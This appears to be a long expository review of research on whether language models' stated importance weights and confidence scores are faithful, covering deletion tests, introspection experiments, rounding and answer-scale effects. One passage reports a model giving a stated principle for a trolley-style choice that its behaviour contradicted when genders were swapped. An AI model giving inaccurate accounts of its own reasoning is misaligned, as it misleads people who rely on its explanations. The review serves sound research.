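A user can also ask a model to explain an answer with importance weights, which are numbers for how much each word or factor mattered to its decision. For example, a model that classifies a film review as positive might give "wonderful" a weight of 0.9 and "the" a weight of 0. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what influenced the answer.

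Researchers can test importance weights by deleting the words with the highest weights and checking whether the prediction changes. They can also infer weights from many of the model's choices and compare them with the weights the model states. Heaping can badly distort the deletion test but usually has little effect on the comparison with choices.

### Deleting the words with the highest weights

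Let f(x) be the model's prediction for a text x, such as 0.9 for a review that it is 90% sure is positive. Two common scores use the k words with the highest weights:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the top k words alone)

Suppose a model's prediction is 0.9 on the full text, 0.5 without the three highest-weighted words, and 0.8 with only those three. Comprehensiveness is the drop from removing the words, 0.4, and sufficiency is the drop from keeping only them, 0.1. Good weights give high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Researchers often repeat the calculation for several different numbers of top-weighted words and average the results.

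Deletion rank correlation tests the whole list of weights. The researcher deletes one word at a time, ranks the words by how much the prediction falls, and correlates this ranking with the ranking by weight. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) report what they believe is the first rigorous test of word weights written by a language model. They gave ChatGPT 100 sentences from film reviews and asked it to give every word and punctuation mark a weight from −1 to 1, to three decimal places. ChatGPT also classed each review as positive or negative and gave a confidence from 0 to 1, which the researchers used as the prediction because they had no access to token probabilities. ChatGPT wrote the weights before its verdict in one condition and after it in the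 other.

Huang and colleagues compared these weights with the results of two standard methods. Occlusion deletes each word in turn and uses the change in the prediction as the word's weight. LIME deletes random sets of words and fits a linear regression to the resulting predictions.

| Order | Source of the weights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Verdicts flipped by deleting the top word | Deletion rank correlation |
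|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights first | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 0.00 |
| Weights first | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | −0.02 |
| Weights first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | −0.03 |
| Verdict first | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | −0.02 |
| Verdict first | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.02 |
| Verdict first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | −0.01 |

No method was clearly best. ChatGPT's own weights did about as well as LIME's, which took an average of 183 extra predictions per sentence to compute. Yet the three methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. Huang and colleagues suggest that all three may be mediocre, or that the tests may lack the power to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The small sample also limits that power. With 100 sentences, a flip rate of 16% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so many of the differences in that column could be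 due to chance.

### Rounded weights and rounded predictions

The sentences had 18.2 words on average, but ChatGPT used only 2.72 distinct weights per sentence when it wrote the weights first, and 5.69 when it gave the verdict first. The weights were mostly round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75, although ChatGPT was asked for three decimal places.

One review praises a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". When ChatGPT wrote the weights before its verdict, it gave "wonderful" 1, five other words 0.5, "conflicted" −0.5, and the remaining eleven words and punctuation marks 0. A test that deletes the top three words must delete "wonderful" and two of the five words at 0.5. Huang and colleagues chose among the ten possible pairs at random. When ChatGPT gave the verdict first, it used seven distinct weights for the same review, and "conflicted" got 0.8 instead of −0.5.

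Some of these ties may be accurate. Words such as "to" and "of" may have no effect on the verdict, so 0 could be the right weight for each, just as 100 is the right confidence for a fact one is sure of. The five words at 0.5 are harder to explain this way. ChatGPT may have rounded finer estimates or, like Carla with her chance of rain, had only a rough indication that these words were positive.

ChatGPT rounded its predictions too. Suppose it rounds to the nearest 0.1, and deleting a word actually lowers its confidence by 0.02. If its confidence is equally likely to fall anywhere between two round values, the deletion will leave the rounded prediction unchanged 80% of the time and lower it by 0.1 the other 20%. The average change is still 0.02, so a score such as comprehensiveness can still be accurate when averaged over many sentences. But the measured effect of any single word is mostly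 noise, which makes tests that depend on one word at a time less reliable.

Deleting a single word left the prediction unchanged for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT wrote the weights first, and for 54.5% when it gave the verdict first. Rounding may explain this, but ChatGPT may also have guessed the missing word or ignored the gap. In one example, deleting "greatest" from a sentence about "One of the greatest" films lowered the prediction from 0.9 to 0.8. The prediction stayed at 0.8 as more words were deleted, until deleting "One" lowered it to 0.5.

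Huang and colleagues attribute the near-zero rank correlations to these ties, but ties are probably not the whole explanation. Occlusion should score 1 on this test, because its weights are the very changes in prediction that the test measures. If the analyst breaks ties at random and independently in both rankings, the expected correlation for a sentence of n words is

1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n)

Here t is the number of words in each tied group. For 18 words, 15 with no effect and the other three with equal effects, this gives 0.42. If ten have no effect and eight have equal effects, it gives 0.74. These examples roughly match the shares of words without effect in the two conditions, but the correlations for occlusion were 0.00 and −0.02. Sentences in which no deletion changes the prediction would lower the average, though hardly to zero. The calculation may have had some other problem, so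 the near-zero correlations are weak evidence against ChatGPT's weights.

### Less round weights, but still few of them

Huang and colleagues tried to get finer weights by showing ChatGPT worked examples with values such as 0.8694 and −0.1285. The new weights were less round, but ChatGPT still used few distinct values. In the example they print, it assigned only eight distinct weights to 25 words and punctuation marks, 15 of which got 0.033.

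One of the worked examples gave "the" a weight of 0.033 and "great" a weight of 0.825, and ChatGPT copied both weights for the same words in the new sentence. The 0.033 looks like a default for words that seem unimportant. A count of round numbers would suggest that the examples had eliminated the heaping, although the weights carried little more information about the sentence.

Huang and colleagues think the round weights come from training that makes ChatGPT imitate people, who can't give precise weights for single words either. They did not test this against a model without that training. However, the copied numbers show that ChatGPT can produce weights by imitation, without measuring anything about its own decision.

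### How ties limit a rank correlation

As with AUROC, the cost of ties depends on how many pairs they leave unordered. Kendall's tau-a is a rank correlation that makes this easy to see:

tau-a = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a model gives 18 words only three distinct weights, in groups of 10, 5 and 3. There are 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs of words. The number of tied pairs is

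10 × 9 / 2 + 5 × 4 / 2 + 3 × 2 / 2 = 45 + 10 + 3 = 58

The model has ordered only the other 95 pairs. If the words' true effects all differ and the model has put every word in the right group, tau-a is 95 / 153 = 0.62, the highest score possible for an explanation with these three groups.

Other rank correlations penalise the same ties less. Kendall's tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties, and Spearman's correlation compares the words' positions in the two rankings.

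| Measure | Best score with groups of 10, 5 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-a | 0.62 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.79 |
| Spearman's correlation, ties broken at random | 0.80 on average |
| Spearman's correlation, tied words share their average rank | 0.90 |

A score of 0.6 could therefore mean a perfect explanation with three levels or a flawed one with 18, depending on the measure. Reporting the highest score that the ties allow would help readers distinguish these cases. For the review about the soldier, the limit on tau-a is 0.58 for the weights that ChatGPT wrote first and 0.78 for those it wrote after the verdict. For the sentence with the copied numbers, the limit is 0.64, close to the limit for the three groups, even though hardly any of the weights are round.

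Rank correlation works better when the weights have many distinct values. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares Spearman's rank correlation with cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of weights point in the same direction. Spearman's correlation separated good explanations from bad ones more clearly for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But those weights were computed by methods such as LIME, so the weights presumably contained far fewer ties than those the model writes itself.

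Rounding lowers the correlation between true and reported weights much less on a wide scale. Suppose true weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, and a model knows them exactly but reports them more coarsely. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, would be as follows.

| What the model reports | Correlation with the true weights |
|---|---|
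| The nearest multiple of 10 | 0.999 |
| The nearest multiple of 50 | 0.97 |
| Only whether the weight is positive or negative | 0.87 |

The number of distinct weights matters more than whether they are round. Rounding to tens would affect even tau-a only slightly, because only about 5% of pairs would be tied.

### Comparing stated weights with choices

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used a scale from −100 to 100 and knew roughly what the right answers were. They invented 100 characters who each had to choose between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights, wᵢ, and chose the option with the higher total:

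total = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + w₅ × a₅

Here aᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, rescaled so all five attributes are comparable. A negative weight means the character prefers less of that attribute.

The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training examples. The models then made new choices for each character, and a logistic regression on these choices gave the weights the models actually used, much as Ross and Lo inferred which client details drove portfolio allocations.

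In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models similar pairs of options and asked how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The models could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, which they could no longer see, or from common sense, because the weights were random.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inferred from choices and the characters' assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
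| Reported and inferred weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported and inferred weights for new characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the characters in the last two rows, the models had learned no random weights and relied on their existing ideas of what such people would want. As a check, the researchers asked the original models, which had never seen the choices, for the same reports, and these had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' inferred weights. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, calls the study the most carefully controlled positive result in this field. It also notes that the method tests knowledge of stable preferences, whereas word weights like ChatGPT's concern a single answer.

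The models' reports clearly contained some information about their own preferences, but the correlations do not show how precise the reports were and would barely reveal heaping. A model that reported only the sign of each weight, and got it right 81% of the time, would reach a correlation of 0.87 × (0.81 − 0.19) = 0.54, the same as GPT-4o.

The paper gives no count of round or distinct values. Each reported weight is the mean of up to ten reports, and averaging would hide any rounding, as it does in forecasts. Plunkett and colleagues have made their data public, and counting the round and distinct values in the individual reports would show how much the models rounded.

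Training on accurate reports may well have reduced any rounding, since few of the random weights in its examples were round. But less rounding cannot account for all of the improvement. Even if GPT-4o had at first reported only the direction of each weight, removing this coarseness would have raised its correlation only from 0.54 to about 0.54 / 0.87 = 0.62. It rose to 0.74, so the estimates behind the reports must have improved.

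The individual reports could also help distinguish the three explanations for heaping. A researcher could collect every attribute for which a model reported 50 and look at the weights inferred from its choices. If the model rounded accurate estimates to the nearest ten, most of the inferred weights should lie near 50. If its reports were accurate only about direction, the weights should be spread over the positive half of the scale. If 50 was a default answer, they should be spread over the whole scale. The inferred weights also contain errors, so the researcher would need many choices per character.

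*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models. The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to choose well long before it could report its weights. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, the two figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Rounding cannot explain the poor early reports, because even rounding to the nearest 50 would have lowered a correlation of 0.83 only to about 0.81. Rounding also cannot produce the negative correlations between reports and choices found in two smaller models that chose well.

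Atkinson and colleagues also averaged the reports, over 24 prompts. They rescaled each character's weights so that the largest was exactly 100 or −100, which makes one in five of the right answers round by design. A count of round numbers would need to be adjusted for this. If about a fifth of the other right answers are multiples of five by chance, about 36% of a perfectly accurate model's answers would be round.

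*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared two ways for models to report what drove their choices, scoring every attribute and naming the most important one. Eight model settings chose between options such as two drugs, each described as low, medium or high on four attributes. The models named the attribute that had mattered most, and in a separate conversation they scored each attribute from 0 to 1. A regression on earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' new choices. The attribute it identified as decisive matched the one the models named 61.0% of the time and the one they scored highest 61.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random guess.

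The models did no better when they only had to name an attribute, so heaped scores cannot explain most of the mismatch. The cause may be the models' limited knowledge of their own choices or error in the regression, which is only an approximation.

### Tests without numerical weights

Researchers can avoid tied weights by asking for a complete ranking instead. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025) compares a model's ranking of the factors in a decision with the ranking that results from removing each factor in turn. However, a complete ranking has to order even factors that the model cannot distinguish, so some of the order may be arbitrary.

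Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations without using weights or confidences. They asked a model to list the words it needed for a verdict, blanked out those words, and showed it the text again in a new conversation. If the list was right, the model should now answer "unknown". In another test, they asked the model to edit the text so that its verdict would change, then checked whether the verdict changed.

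The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. For film reviews, Llama 2's most faithful explanations were the edited texts, Mistral's were the word lists and Falcon 40B's were the blanked-out texts. These tests cannot show whether one listed word mattered more than another. A model could also pass the blanking test by removing the entire text, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

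Different kinds of explanation from the same model can also contradict each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The features that ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 weighted highest often differed from the ones they changed when they had to reverse the decision. Tied weights could explain some of this disagreement, because they leave it unclear which features rank highest.

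Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation in ordinary words helps an observer predict the model's other answers. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would decide about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes:

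NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 75% to 80%, NSG is 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. An NSG of 0 means the explanations do not help, and a negative value means they mislead the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, with five predictors. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across models, so every model's explanations helped on average. NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 42.8% for diabetes.

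Much of this gain does not require self-knowledge, because a good explanation of why anyone might give that answer helps the predictor almost as much as the model's own. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

An average gain can also hide seriously misleading explanations. For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

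NSG avoids heaped weights but loses most of the detail that numerical weights could provide. It scores the explanation as a whole, so it cannot show whether a patient's age mattered twice as much as their cholesterol. The score also depends on which similar cases are chosen and how good the predictors are. The predictors guess only yes-or-no answers, which are even coarser than ChatGPT's rounded confidences. If a change in age lowers a model's probability of heart disease from 90% to 60%, the answer remains yes, and a predictor that guesses no change will be right even if the explanation never mentions age.

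## Experiments that change the answer scale

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin made the bump at 50 in human answers disappear by changing the response scale. Researchers can test a model the same way, by asking it the same questions on a different scale. If the model rounds a finer belief, its answers on the new scale should reflect the same belief, rounded differently, whereas a preference for certain numbers should produce those numbers again, even where they stand for a different level of confidence.

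Dai and Wang changed the scale in three ways. They varied the number of steps, from a scale of 0 to 5 up to one of 0 to 100. They raised the lower limit, to as high as 60. And they used odd ranges such as 0 to 73 and 3 to 38. The lowest number always meant no confidence at all and the highest absolute certainty. To compare the scales, they converted each report c on a scale from l to u into a fraction:

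confidence = (c − l) / (u − l)

A 19 on the scale from 0 to 20 and a 95 on the scale from 0 to 100 both become 0.95.

### Meta-d' and the efficiency ratio

Dai and Wang's main measure, meta-d', comes from the psychology of perception. They call a report "high" if it exceeds a cut-off and "low" otherwise. Let H be the share of right answers with high confidence and F the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then

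meta-d' = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. If 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d' is 0.84. If the two shares are equal, meta-d' is 0.

The efficiency ratio is meta-d' / d', where d' is meant to measure how well the model performs the task itself. In psychology, d' might describe how well a person can tell whether a faint light appeared, and meta-d' how well the person's confidence separates right from wrong judgements. A ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of that information is lost.

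### The number of steps

The table gives Dai and Wang's results for each scale. The first two measures are averages over seven models, the six from their main study and Llama 3 8B. The ECE is an average over only those six.

| Scale | Possible values | Meta-d' | Efficiency ratio | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
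| 0 to 50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

All seven models had their highest efficiency ratio on the scale from 0 to 20. The gain over the usual 0 to 100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama 3 8B and was statistically significant for every model. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point. Dai and Wang therefore recommend the 0 to 20 scale as an alternative.

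Finer resolution cannot explain the gain. The 21 values from 0 to 20 correspond to the 21 multiples of five from 0 to 100, which already made up 89% to 97% of the models' reports. If a model simply divided its usual number by five, its scores would hardly change.

On the MMLU questions, GPT-5.2 still preferred numbers ending in 0 or 5 when it used the 0–20 scale, where 15 means 75% and 20 means 100%. Multiples of five made up 61.3% of its reports, although they are only 5 of the 21 possible values. If the model had only divided its original answers by five, that share could have been at most 59.2%, because 40.8% of those answers were 95, which becomes 19.

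The reports also became more varied, with entropy rising from 1.48 to 2.85 bits for GPT-5.2 and from 1.95 to 3.02 bits for Llama 4 Maverick. The printed starting values are too low, but GPT-5.2's published shares imply a starting entropy of at least 1.9 bits, which is still well below 2.85. The use of natural logarithms cannot explain the error, because Maverick's printed entropy on the 0 to 20 scale at a temperature of 1 was 3.35, above the maximum of 3.04 for 21 values in natural logarithms.

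### Problems with the efficiency ratio

Dai and Wang calculate d' and meta-d' with formulas that differ only in their cut-off. Both compare how often right and wrong answers have high confidence. For d', they use the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion" but give no value for it. If the two cut-offs were equal, the ratio of meta-d' to d' would always be 1. The ratio therefore compares two measures of confidence instead of comparing confidence with task performance.

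The d' values implied by the paper's published figures do not track accuracy, although d' is supposed to measure performance. Dividing meta-d' by the meta-d'/d' ratio gives a d' of about 2.0 for both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-30B, but the paper's main table gives them accuracies of 81% and 68%. For Llama 4 Scout, the implied d' falls from 2.00 on the 0 to 100 scale to 1.87 on the 0 to 20 scale, while its accuracy hardly changes. Scout's meta-d' rises by only 2%, so most of the 9% rise in its ratio comes from the lower d'.

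The cut-offs for meta-d' also affect the scales differently. Dai and Wang chose 0.9 and 0.95, and a report counts as high only if it is above the cut-off.

| Scale | Reports above 0.9 | Reports above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

A model that would report 95 on the usual scale has to choose between 9 and 10 on the 0 to 10 scale, and only a 10 counts as high. This may explain part of the poor results for the two coarsest scales. It is less likely to explain the difference between 0 to 20 and 0 to 100, because the cut-offs treat multiples of five on the longer scale the same as the matching values on the shorter one. But the choice between the two cut-offs matters a great deal, because GPT-5.2's many 95s are above the first and not the second. The results tables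 give one figure per model and scale without stating the cut-off.

The size of meta-d' is hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracies. Those accuracies imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for about 71% of its right answers and 59% of its wrong ones. If only reports of 100 counted as high, its meta-d' would be

Φ⁻¹(0.71) − Φ⁻¹(0.59) = 0.55 − 0.23 = 0.32

The paper gives a meta-d' of 1.42. Each cut-off also includes some confidence reports below 100, but these could raise meta-d' to that value only if 95% of all right answers were above the cut-off and every wrong answer above it had a confidence of exactly 100.

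The gains are also suspiciously uniform. For each of the six main models, the gain from switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale differs by at most 0.01 among the three question sets. Judging by Dai and Wang's confidence intervals for all the questions together, chance alone should make the gain on a single set vary by about 0.02 to 0.03. GPT-5.2's gain was also exactly 0.03 at all three temperatures, with a prompt that described it as a calibrated forecaster, and with a reversed scale on which the lowest number meant certainty.

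AUROC would be a better test because it needs no cut-off, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0 to 100 scale.

### Calibration on shorter scales

The ECE results depend on the choice of bins, though not on meta-d'. On MMLU, the improvement from the 0 to 20 scale was large with equal-width bins but almost disappeared with equal-mass bins.

| Model | Bins | ECE, 0 to 100 | ECE, 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
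| GPT-5.2 | Equal-width | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| GPT-5.2 | Equal-mass | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Equal-width | 0.115 | 0.082 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Equal-mass | 0.078 | 0.075 |

One bin for each reported value would settle the matter.

Rounding alone raises ECE on very short scales. A report of 5 on the 0 to 5 scale covers beliefs from 90% to 100%, so a calibrated reporter whose beliefs are spread evenly over that range seems overconfident by five points, compared with 1.25 points at the top of the 0 to 20 scale. Average ECE was about 0.04 higher on the 0 to 5 scale than on the 0 to 20 scale, and rounding could explain most of that difference.

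The best-supported result is that models spread their reports more widely on the 0 to 20 scale and were no worse calibrated than on the usual scale. The evidence is too weak to show that their confidence separates right from wrong answers better.

### Raised lower limits

Dai and Wang found that raising the lower limit of the answer scale to 20 made little difference. Raising it to 60 reduced the average efficiency ratio of the six main models from 0.77 to 0.58 and increased their average ECE from 0.13 to 0.20.

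The ratio has the same weaknesses here, but the ECE shows that the models did not just repeat their favourite numbers. On a scale from 60 to 100, a report of 95 means

(95 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 87.5%

On the usual scale, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions where it reported 95. On the changed scale, a report of 95 corresponds to 87.5% confidence, so repeating those 95s would have reduced its overconfidence on these questions from 10 points to 2.5. Instead, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. Dai and Wang found that the reports on the changed scale crowded near the upper limit, so GPT-5.2 must have moved many of them closer to 100.

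The reports were also more crowded on the scale from 60 to 100 than a simple conversion would make them. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports covered 12.4% of the usual scale, which corresponds to about 5 points on the 40-point scale, but they covered only 2.9 points there. Digit preference could contribute, because the top tenth of the usual scale has three multiples of five (90, 95 and 100), while the top tenth of the new scale (96 to 100) has only one.

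### Odd ranges

The odd ranges test digit preference more directly because their limits are not round. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the six models. An answer counts as outside the range only if it is beyond a limit by more than 5% of the range's width.

| Range | Round share | Answers outside the range | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 88.7–96.5% | 0.0–0.1% | 0.62–0.92 |
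| 0 to 97 | 85.3–93.8% | 0.4–1.2% | 0.60–0.90 |
| 0 to 73 | 71.2–82.6% | 1.8–5.8% | 0.53–0.85 |
| 7 to 79 | 69.8–81.2% | 2.1–6.1% | 0.52–0.85 |
| 14 to 86 | 68.5–80.1% | 2.4–6.5% | 0.52–0.84 |
| 3 to 38 | 58.3–68.4% | 8.6–21.2% | 0.40–0.72 |

About 20% of the whole numbers in each range are multiples of five. Compared with that baseline, heaping remained strong in every range, even 3 to 38.

On the usual scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of the questions. If those reports reflected complete certainty, it should have answered 97 to the same questions on the scale from 0 to 97, and its share of round numbers should have fallen to about 30%. The share fell only to 93.8%, so at most 6.2% of its reports were 97. Gemini apparently replaced most of its 100s with a round number below the maximum, probably 95. Many of its 100s therefore did not reflect a firm belief that the answer was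 certain, and its choice between "certain" and "almost certain" depended on which number was round.

The lower efficiency on odd ranges has several possible causes. A model that is 95% confident should answer 69 on the scale from 0 to 73, and 36 on the scale from 3 to 38. Finding these numbers takes arithmetic, which the model may get wrong. Qwen3-30B gave 21.2% of its answers outside the range from 3 to 38, which suggests that it sometimes answered without using the scale. It is unclear whether the efficiency ratios include these answers.

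### Scales for grading

Studies of models as graders reach conflicting conclusions about the best scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models' grades agreed best with people's on a scale from 0 to 5. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that models graded more consistently out of 100 than out of 5.

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six datasets and included chatbot answers, summaries and pairs of sentences to compare for similarity. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which divides the variation in scores into three parts:

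ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(graders) + V(rest))

V(items) is the variation due to real differences between items, V(graders) is the variation due to some graders being stricter than others, and V(rest) is all other variation. Suppose people give three summaries 2, 3 and 4 points, and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the model scores every summary one point higher.

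| Scale | ICC among people | ICC among models | ICC between people and models | Average gap between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% of the scale |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The advantage of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small. The difference in ICC is 0.013, and with 150 items, an ICC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The 0 to 5 scale gave better agreement for only three of the six models. Llama 3.3 70B did equally well on both scales, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B did better on 0 to 100.

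The poor result for 0 to 10 may have more to do with the people than with the models. The students also used all three scales, and agreement among the six men was 0.836 on 0 to 10, compared with 0.904 on 0 to 5 and 0.898 on 0 to 100. Agreement among the six women hardly changed. The models' agreement with the men also fell much more on 0 to 10 than their agreement with the women, while the models agreed with one another most on that scale.

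The experiment also does not test whether a scale with fewer steps is better, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale. A grader could write 4.35 on the 0 to 5 scale, which is as precise as 87 out of 100.

The scale affected the models' scores when the task was more subjective. After conversion to a common scale, a model's scores on the three scales had an average ICC of 0.96 for moral choices and 0.74 for chatbot answers. Mistral 7B's ICC for chatbot answers was only 0.48. Some of this disagreement is probably random, since the models sampled tokens at a temperature of 1 and would not have given identical scores twice even on the same scale.

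### Why finer grades seem more consistent

*TrustJudge* uses a different measure, the conflict ratio. A model grades two answers separately and also chooses the better one in a direct comparison. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs for which the grades and the choice disagree.

| Model | Conflicts, graded out of 5 | Conflicts, graded out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 24.5% |
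| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.4% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 24.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to information that a five-point scale loses. However, equal grades count as a conflict whenever the model prefers one answer in the direct comparison. A model that used all five grades equally often would give equal grades to 20% of random pairs, so its conflict ratio could be 20% even if it never contradicted itself in any other way.

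Adding a random decimal to each grade would break these ties, half of them correctly by chance, and would cut the conflict ratio from 20% to 10% without adding any information. The actual improvements are much smaller, at 2 to 5 percentage points. They could reflect finer judgements, but they could also come from a model like Carla, which makes up the last digit when pressed for one. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because breaking ties at random doesn't change its expected value.

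The conflict ratio can also penalise finer grades, because a pair counts as a conflict if the direct comparison ends in a tie but the grades differ. The net effect of a finer scale therefore depends on how often each kind of tie occurs.

The two studies are compatible, since a model can rank answers consistently and still be much stricter than people. Ties and ranking matter most to researchers who want to compare answers. For a teacher who needs the model to mark to the same standard as a human colleague, absolute agreement is more important.

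### The number of categories for people

Research on questionnaires also finds that adding categories helps only up to a point. Dai and Wang cite studies that put the best number for people at five to seven, compared with the 21 they recommend for models. They suggest that long scales tire people, whereas models are limited by how common each number is in training text. They did not test this explanation, and they tried only five scale lengths, so the best length could be anywhere between 11 and 51 values.

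The best number of answer options for people also depends on the task and the person. Li and colleagues cite studies in which people who judged computer-written text agreed better on fine or continuous scales than on coarse ones. Superforecasters could use more levels of probability than average forecasters. Seven categories may be enough to express a person's opinion of a shop or an attitude, but an expert forecaster can often make finer distinctions. For the same reason, there is probably no single best number for all models and tasks.

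### Words, letters and decimals

Researchers can also replace whole numbers with decimals, letters or phrases. Decimals alone do not prevent heaping. In LifeEval, models reported probabilities from 0 to 1, and more than half of them still almost always rounded.

In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) tested 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 sets of questions. As part of this test, they compared four formats for confidence scores: a percentage, a decimal from 0 to 1, a letter from E to A, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". They converted the five letters and the five phrases to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

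This conversion affects measured calibration by itself. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always gives the highest confidence available. On the percentage scale it answers 100, and its ECE is 0.20. With phrases it answers "very high", and its ECE is 0.10 only because the researchers chose to count that phrase as 0.9.

The wording of the request also mattered. The smaller models improved most when asked for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a confidence score. The larger models did best with a prompt that combined this wording with a longer explanation and five worked examples, which had unrounded confidences such as 0.47 and 0.89. With that prompt, their confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 points on average. But it made the smaller models worse, and the smallest often copied confidences from the examples, as ChatGPT did with word weights. Yang and colleagues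 had to discard those answers.

The format can change the reported confidence even when the answer stays the same. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence in seven ways, including scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100%, and a list of 13 phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". They measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidences for the same answer. Robustness was 0.913 across the seven confidence prompts and 0.986 when they changed only the wording of the original question prompt. A model's confidence thus typically varied by about 9 percentage points with the format and 1 or 2 with the wording of the instruction to answer.

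Part of the variation comes from converting phrases to numbers. Xia and colleagues counted "almost certain" as 0.95, so a model that always chose the top of the scale would get 1.0 from the five numerical prompts and 0.95 from the two with phrases. That difference alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.02. The numerical formats agreed better with one another than with the phrases. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble when each phrase had a letter. The experiment did not measure calibration for each format, so it shows that the choice of format matters but not which one is best.

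### Odds and two-step questions

Asking for odds instead of percentages would move the round numbers to different probabilities. A confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, 95% is 19 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. Round odds of 10, 20, 50 and 100 to 1 correspond to 90.9%, 95.2%, 98.0% and 99.0%. A model that tends to give round numbers would therefore have more round answers available near the top of the scale, where most reports fall.

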